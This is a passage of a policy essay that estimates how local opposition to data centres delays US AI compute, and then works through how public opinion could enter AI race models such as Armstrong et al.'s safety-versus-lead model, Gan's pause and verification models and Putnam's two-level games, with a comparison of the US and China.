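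Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June 2026 to expect the first deliveries in early 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029. They say organised opposition slowed every step. But the project would probably have been late even without local opposition, because it needed a new pipeline and barely met an emissions limit.

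### Where blocked projects go

Large companies often hold land in several places, so they can build in another county when one refuses them. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who withdraw before a public vote, because a formal rejection would encourage opponents elsewhere. These developers then apply in a friendlier county, change the design, or choose former industrial land that needs fewer approvals. Bernstein finds that data centres are moving inland from the coasts.

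A developer that relocates may find worse power or fibre connections at the new site, and has to start some of the permits again. Relocation also works only while somewhere else is willing to accept the data centre. In July, Live in the Future recommended the cities of Texas, Georgia and Indiana to developers because they had large plans and no moratorium bills pending. By November, Texas and Georgia had both elected governors who wanted a pause.

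Morgan Stanley expects the largest cloud companies to invest more abroad if American electricity stays scarce. But some foreign communities also object to data centres, and Data Center Watch now tracks campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

### Bills, water or AI?

Most opponents seem to object to the buildings more than to the technology. Residents often complain about their electricity bills, water, land and noise. One resident told local media that consumers, not the developer, pay for improvements to the grid. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) also lists AI's threat to jobs among the reasons more than 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their area.

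The rules that politicians propose also mostly concern the local effects of data centres rather than what AI models can do. In the second quarter of 2026, 30 state legislatures introduced or adopted measures on the location of data centres or their use of electricity and water. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants a moratorium until the state has laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed is unusual because its purpose is to slow AI.

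Opponents' motives matter because companies can pay to solve local problems. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Meta has a $1 billion fund for towns that accept its data centres, and several of the largest companies have promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. If opponents mainly care about bills and water, these offers should win some of them over, but they would do little to persuade someone who thinks AI will destroy jobs or escape human control.

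Distrust of AI may still make people less willing to put up with a data centre's noise or water use. No survey has tested this properly, for example by asking people about two buildings that are identical except that one is for AI. If local effects explain nearly all the opposition, polls about AI won't predict where people will oppose data centres, and a country enthusiastic about AI could face as much resistance as a distrustful one.

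### New governors

State governments can do more than towns to stop construction. Before the election, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a halt to data-centre permits and paused nearly 50 gigawatts of requests to connect to the grid, but he still lost to Hinojosa. The legislative session that could pass the laws she wants ends in mid-2027, so her moratorium might last only about six months, or much longer if lawmakers can't agree.

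Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a conditional moratorium on data centres, and Maine's next governor wants a pause. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause, and Democrats there won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

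A different election result might not have changed much in Ohio. The Republican candidate there, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted developers to pay full property tax and give their neighbours free electricity. Before the election, Morgan Stanley said the debate had moved from whether to restrict data centres to how to restrict them, and that both parties supported ending tax breaks for them. It thought the commissions that regulate electricity companies might have the most lasting effect, because their decisions are legally durable.

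After the election, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 gigawatts of U.S. data centre capacity due in 2028 would open in 2029 instead. It expects the companies to go ahead with the postponed projects, and it expects almost no effect in 2027 because projects due that year already have permits or are under construction (EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026)).

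### From lost capacity to lost months

Suppose that computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and that opposition always removes a share *s* of it. The remaining computing power then reaches any given level later, once growth has made up for the missing share. That takes *d* years, where *g* to the power *d* equals 1/(1 − *s*), so:

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

With Epoch AI's growth factor of 2.5, losing 10% costs 0.105/0.916, or 0.115 years, which is about 1.4 months.

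The table also gives the delay in reaching a given number of gigawatts. This delay is longer because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so gigawatts grow more slowly than computing power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) projects that the capacity added in the United States each year will rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, a factor of about 1.41 a year.

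| Share lost | Basis | Delay in computing power | Delay in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Morgan Stanley's 5 GW, at the end of 2028 | 0.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | Example | 1.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 11% | Bernstein's stranded share | 1.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 30% | Example | 4.7 months | 12.3 months |
| 45% | All planned capacity in the states Goldman Sachs identifies | 7.8 months | 20.7 months |

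The 5 gigawatts is 7% of the roughly 72 that would have power by then, based on Morgan Stanley's figures. The 45% is an extreme case, because it would happen only if those states stopped everything and nobody built a replacement elsewhere.

The delay in computing power is more relevant to AI development, and the estimate of 1.5 months may still be too high. If half of Bernstein's stranded capacity moves elsewhere without much delay, the estimate falls to about 0.7 months. Developers can also reserve their existing computing power for training and serve fewer customers, so the best models might not arrive late at all. If a moratorium ends and companies catch up, the delay disappears.

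The formula also assumes that the share lost stays constant, which keeps the delay constant too. If opposition reduces the growth rate itself, the delay gets longer every year. If computing power grew 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would be about two months behind after one year and nearly six months behind after three. Opposition could reduce the growth rate by blocking the power lines, pipelines and gas plants that many sites depend on. Blocking individual sites is unlikely to have this effect while developers have other land to use.

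## How should differences in public opinion enter models of an AI race?

Race models are simplified mathematical descriptions of rivals competing to develop a technology first. Researchers use them to study when competition makes developers take more risks. Public opinion could change the result by delaying one country more than another, making governments demand more safety, or changing how much each side minds losing. Opposition to data centres might delay American developers by a month or two, which would probably shrink their lead over China without ending it.

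### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

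A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

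s = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader chose a higher safety level than that, the follower would cut its own safety and win.

By these formulas, two teams with the greatest enmity and μ = 1 face a 67% risk of disaster on average. With five teams the risk is 83%, and with two teams and half the enmity it is 42%. Knowing teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. If neither of the two teams with the greatest enmity knew any team's capability, including its own, the risk would be only 50%.

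People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to whether their opponent had just played safe. This is only modest support for the model, because governments and companies have much more at stake than players in an experiment.

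### Do race models include public opinion?

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the public, and newer models mostly do too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat each of two countries as a single player that either races towards superintelligence or pauses. The countries' choices depend heavily on how bad they think losing control of AI would be. Roussel and colleagues use opinion polls only as evidence that this perceived harm is rising. In a 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. But a public's fear is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, and Roussel and colleagues list domestic politics among their model's omissions.

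Simulation games come closer to modelling these differences. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games in which people played governments and AI companies. They found that in these games, American elections disrupted long-term strategy, while China's policy was generally more consistent. The players may just have acted out what they already believed about the two countries.

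### Three ways to add it

Public opinion could enter Armstrong and colleagues' model as a delay that reduces a team's capability, a minimum level of safety that a government enforces, or a change in a team's enmity. The table shows each effect in a race where the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5.

| Effect of opinion | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
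| Leader loses half its lead | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both teams lose the same capability | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader must keep safety at 0.5 or more | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both teams must keep safety at 0.5 or more | 0.7 | 30% |
| Follower's enmity rises to 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Follower's enmity falls to 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Delaying the leader shrinks its lead, so it has to give up safety to stay ahead. A safety rule that binds only the leader can be just as harmful. If the leader can't choose a safety level below 0.5, the follower wins by choosing slightly less than 0.3. When the rule binds both teams, the follower can't go below 0.5 either, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win.

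Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards its rivals, but only the follower's enmity affects how safely the winner develops AI. The leader wants to win in any case, so its level of safety depends on how much safety the follower would give up to win. The Chinese government's fear of losing therefore matters more than America's if the United States is ahead, and American attitudes would matter more if China took the lead. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30.

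The follower's attitude also matters most in Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, the loser gets nothing, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. Under their formulas, if uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, the leader would accept a mutual pause if losing control seemed at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The follower would accept only if it seemed at least 2.8 times as bad, so a worried public in the leading country can't produce a stable mutual pause if the follower isn't worried.

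Worry about AI doesn't necessarily make people less competitive. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. They found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Some respondents may think that if a technology is dangerous, their country needs to have it. The same worry could then increase both the demand for safety rules and the fear of falling behind.

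### When delay buys safety

Delaying the leader doesn't always raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that developers learn how to make AI safer while they wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes it in a model of two countries, where safety research adds to knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under several policies.

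| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a limit | 97% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and uses its computing power to serve customers | 71% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

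The 80% is an assumption about a very dangerous future, so the differences between the policies are more informative than the percentages. The monthly limit is harmful because it slows the leader late in the race, when both countries have very capable systems and the follower can nearly catch up. An early pause gives the leader time to learn before the danger is greatest.

These results also assume that the danger ends as soon as one country completes its most advanced AI. If the other country's work remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the leader's 12-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, and even the 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79%.

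The reason a public delays AI matters, as well as the length of the delay. A town that refuses a data centre because of its water use doesn't cause anyone to do more safety research. A law that makes developers test their models might lead to more safety research, but if it binds only one country, it could also help the other country catch up.

In late September 2026, six American AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes that the accord could make AI safer but won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. No Chinese company signed, so the accord doesn't set a shared minimum for the two countries.

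### A six-month lead

Suppose that one country is six months ahead and that public opinion delays both. If they develop AI independently, the new lead is:

new lead = 6 − (leader's delay − follower's delay)

The follower overtakes the leader if the leader's delay exceeds the follower's by more than six months. A country with a very worried public keeps its whole lead if its rival is delayed equally for another reason.

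A follower learns from the leader's products and published research, so it slows down when there is less to learn. In Gan's two-country model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures are judgements, not measurements, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

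The next table applies both assumptions to a range of delays that affect only the leader. Each country otherwise develops at a constant speed. The last two columns use Armstrong and colleagues' formula and start from the same 60% risk as before.

| Leader's delay | Lead remaining, independent follower | Lead remaining, follower learns from leader | Risk, independent follower | Risk, follower learns from leader |
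|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 months | 75% | 77% | 70% | 69% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 80% | 76% |
| 6 months | 0% | 31% | 100% | 88% |
| 9 months | Follower ahead by half the original lead | 12% | 80% | 95% |
| 12 months | Follower ahead by the whole original lead | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Whether the follower learns from the leader hardly matters for a delay of a month or two, but it affects when the follower overtakes a lot. The risk is highest when the countries are level, then falls as the new leader pulls away. The 100% risk for two equal countries follows from the assumption that either would give up any amount of safety for a small advantage, and it isn't a realistic forecast.

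Losing computing power usually delays capability less than proportionally. In Gan's model of competing companies, halving the computing power used for research lengthens 18 months of development to only 22.1 months. This is because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, and slower developers have more chips by the time they reach the later stages.

By the same formula, losing 11% of research computing power would cause a delay of about 0.7 months. In Bernstein's figures, opposition had stranded 11% of planned North American data-centre capacity. Losing 45%, the extreme case in which several states stop all planned building, would cause a delay of about 3.5 months, which is still less than a six-month lead.

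### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of America's real lead over China in 2026 range from about three to nine months. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. In April 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two recent Chinese models and found them four to seven months behind.

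The estimates also change quickly. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, might have eliminated America's expected lead of six to 12 months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3's successor had matched an American model within 93 days.

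These comparisons cover only released models. The real American lead may be larger, because leading American labs have not released some of their most advanced models.

The gap in computing power is probably much larger. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a fivefold gap equals about 21 months of growth. China's models were much less than that far behind, which suggests that its developers make up for a shortage of chips in other ways, including by learning from American work.

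Opposition to data centres has probably delayed AI development in the United States by 0.7 to 1.5 months. That is at most about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but up to half of a three-month one. Estimates of the lead differ by more than this delay, so modellers would improve their forecasts more by measuring the gap between the countries' best models than by measuring public opinion more precisely.

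### A fixed number of months?

The simplest way to include opinion is to subtract a fixed delay, such as one month, from the more worried country's progress. Anyone can then change the delay and see whether the conclusion still holds. Americans have been more worried about AI than people in China for some time. In a 2018 Ford survey that Castro cites, 50% of American adults thought AI would do more harm than good, compared with 28% of adults in China.

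A fixed delay is harder to defend over longer periods, because AI itself changes public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg expect people's preferences to change as they encounter the technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how opinion could shift in either direction. If people come to depend on AI at work and in their personal lives, restraint will seem like a greater sacrifice. Job losses or attacks by criminals using AI could make restraint more popular.

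Public opinion may also change in response to the race. Americans might accept less delay if China were visibly catching up, so the delay would shrink just as it began to matter. But most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast in September 2026, two months after the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since most people may never have heard of Kimi K3.

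The most serious objection is that opinion often has no effect until it crosses a threshold. A single vote can decide whether a politician gets the power to impose a moratorium. Suppose there is a 90% chance that opposition delays the leader by one month and a 10% chance that it causes a 15-month halt. The average delay is 2.4 months, so a country with a six-month lead would stay ahead in a model that used only the average. But in the one case in ten where the halt happens, the follower would overtake it, even with Gan's 12-month catch-up time.

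A fixed delay of zero to two months is probably good enough for a forecast of the next year or two, if the forecast treats a long halt separately. A longer forecast should let the delay change with AI's effects on people's lives and with the laws governments have already passed.

### A sudden halt

A disaster is the most likely reason for a long halt. Suppose an AI system causes many deaths in the United States and the government stops frontier training within days. Germany reacted about as quickly after Fukushima.

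The more Chinese developers rely on American research, the longer the United States could pause AI development before China overtook it. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if most of its progress comes from the leader. It needs six months if it keeps up through its own research alone, and 4.4 if it also has as much computing power as the leader.

The halt might delay AI by less time than it lasts, because companies could keep installing chips while training was illegal and use them all when it resumed. But if investors stopped paying for data centres, the delay would be longer than the halt.

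A disaster could also alarm both the United States and China, though perhaps not equally, since West Germany and France reacted very differently to Chernobyl. If both stopped developing AI, the country that was ahead would stay ahead. If people blamed a foreign government's AI, they might want their own country to go faster. A model of a sudden halt therefore needs separate assumptions about the chance of a disaster, which countries would stop and for how long, and ordinary opinion polls provide little evidence about any of these.

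### Negotiating with a worried public

Public opinion can also affect the race through negotiation. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. At one level governments negotiate with each other, and at the other each government has to win enough support at home for the agreement. The agreements a country would approve are its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

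A worried public can strengthen its government's bargaining position. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how strict a shared limit on AI should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Americans would accept anything above 40, and the Chinese government anything below 60, so the deal will fall between 40 and 60. If Americans become more worried and reject anything below 55, the American negotiator can truthfully say that a weaker deal would fail at home, and any agreement will be at least 55. If Americans insist on at least 65, there will be no deal because no limit is acceptable to both sides.

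The US can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting support it, so a minority can block it. A public that worries about AI but distrusts China might reject an agreement that would reduce the danger. In any case, as of September 2026, neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested in a slowdown, so there was no negotiation that American worry could strengthen.

Public worry about AI could also make a government's promises more credible. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models disputes between states whose leaders face "audience costs", the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. The same could apply to an agreement on AI. If voters would punish a president for secretly breaking it, a rival has more reason to trust the United States.

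In Gan's example of an agreement, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. Inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time for cheating to be worth no more than cooperation on average. If public anger reduced the value of a successful secret advance from 3.2 to 2.9, a 21% chance would be enough.

Cheaper deterrence could make an agreement last longer. Both countries keep gaining computing power during a pause, so a secret programme could catch up more quickly the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Inspectors then have less time to detect the programme, and monitoring eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. With the public anger, it would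 happen after more than 30 months.

But public anger would help mostly in the country that is behind, because its secret advances become harder to catch. If China is behind, a worried American public would do little to extend the agreement. The Chinese government doesn't face competitive elections and can keep a secret programme out of the news, so the Chinese public would find it harder to punish cheating.

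Too much worry could even undermine the agreement, because each country has to believe the other would resume development if it discovered cheating. In Gan's example, this threat stops being credible if the country that must respond places three times as much value on survival, apart from any value it places on power. A government whose voters were terrified of a race might prefer to let its rival go ahead, and the rival would know this.

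### Is Chinese optimism an advantage?

Klaassen and McDonald make the best case that public support for AI gives China an advantage. They argue that decades of visible improvement have taught Chinese people to expect new technology to benefit them, which makes AI easier to introduce. By their account, 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models, and China has 18 fully automated port terminals with another 27 under construction. A supportive public might also spare China the local fights over data centres that American developers face, and make a sudden moratorium less likely.

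The history of frontier AI doesn't fit this argument well. Chinese people were already more optimistic than Americans in 2018, yet American companies have produced every frontier model since 2023. China might have been further behind with a more worried public, but optimism was not enough to put it ahead. Klaassen and McDonald themselves consider the supply of advanced chips China's main constraint, and public enthusiasm can't make up for a shortage of chips.

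Many of China's advantages don't depend on public opinion. China generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than the United States, the EU and India combined. The government can build a port terminal or data centre without asking local voters.

Optimism could matter more for adoption, although surveys disagree about whether China is ahead in adoption. CSIS points out that relatively few Chinese companies use cloud computing, which makes it harder to spread AI through the economy even when people want it. At the frontier, optimism can at most spare China the delay that worry causes in the United States. That advantage is currently a month or two, but it could be much larger if the United States imposed a long halt and China didn't.

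An optimistic public may also demand less safety. Klaassen and McDonald describe a survey of students at elite Chinese universities in which misaligned AI ranked last among threats to humanity's survival, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If weaker demand for safety made Chinese developers less careful, an accident could destroy the public's optimism, much as food scandals seem to have turned many Chinese people against GM food.
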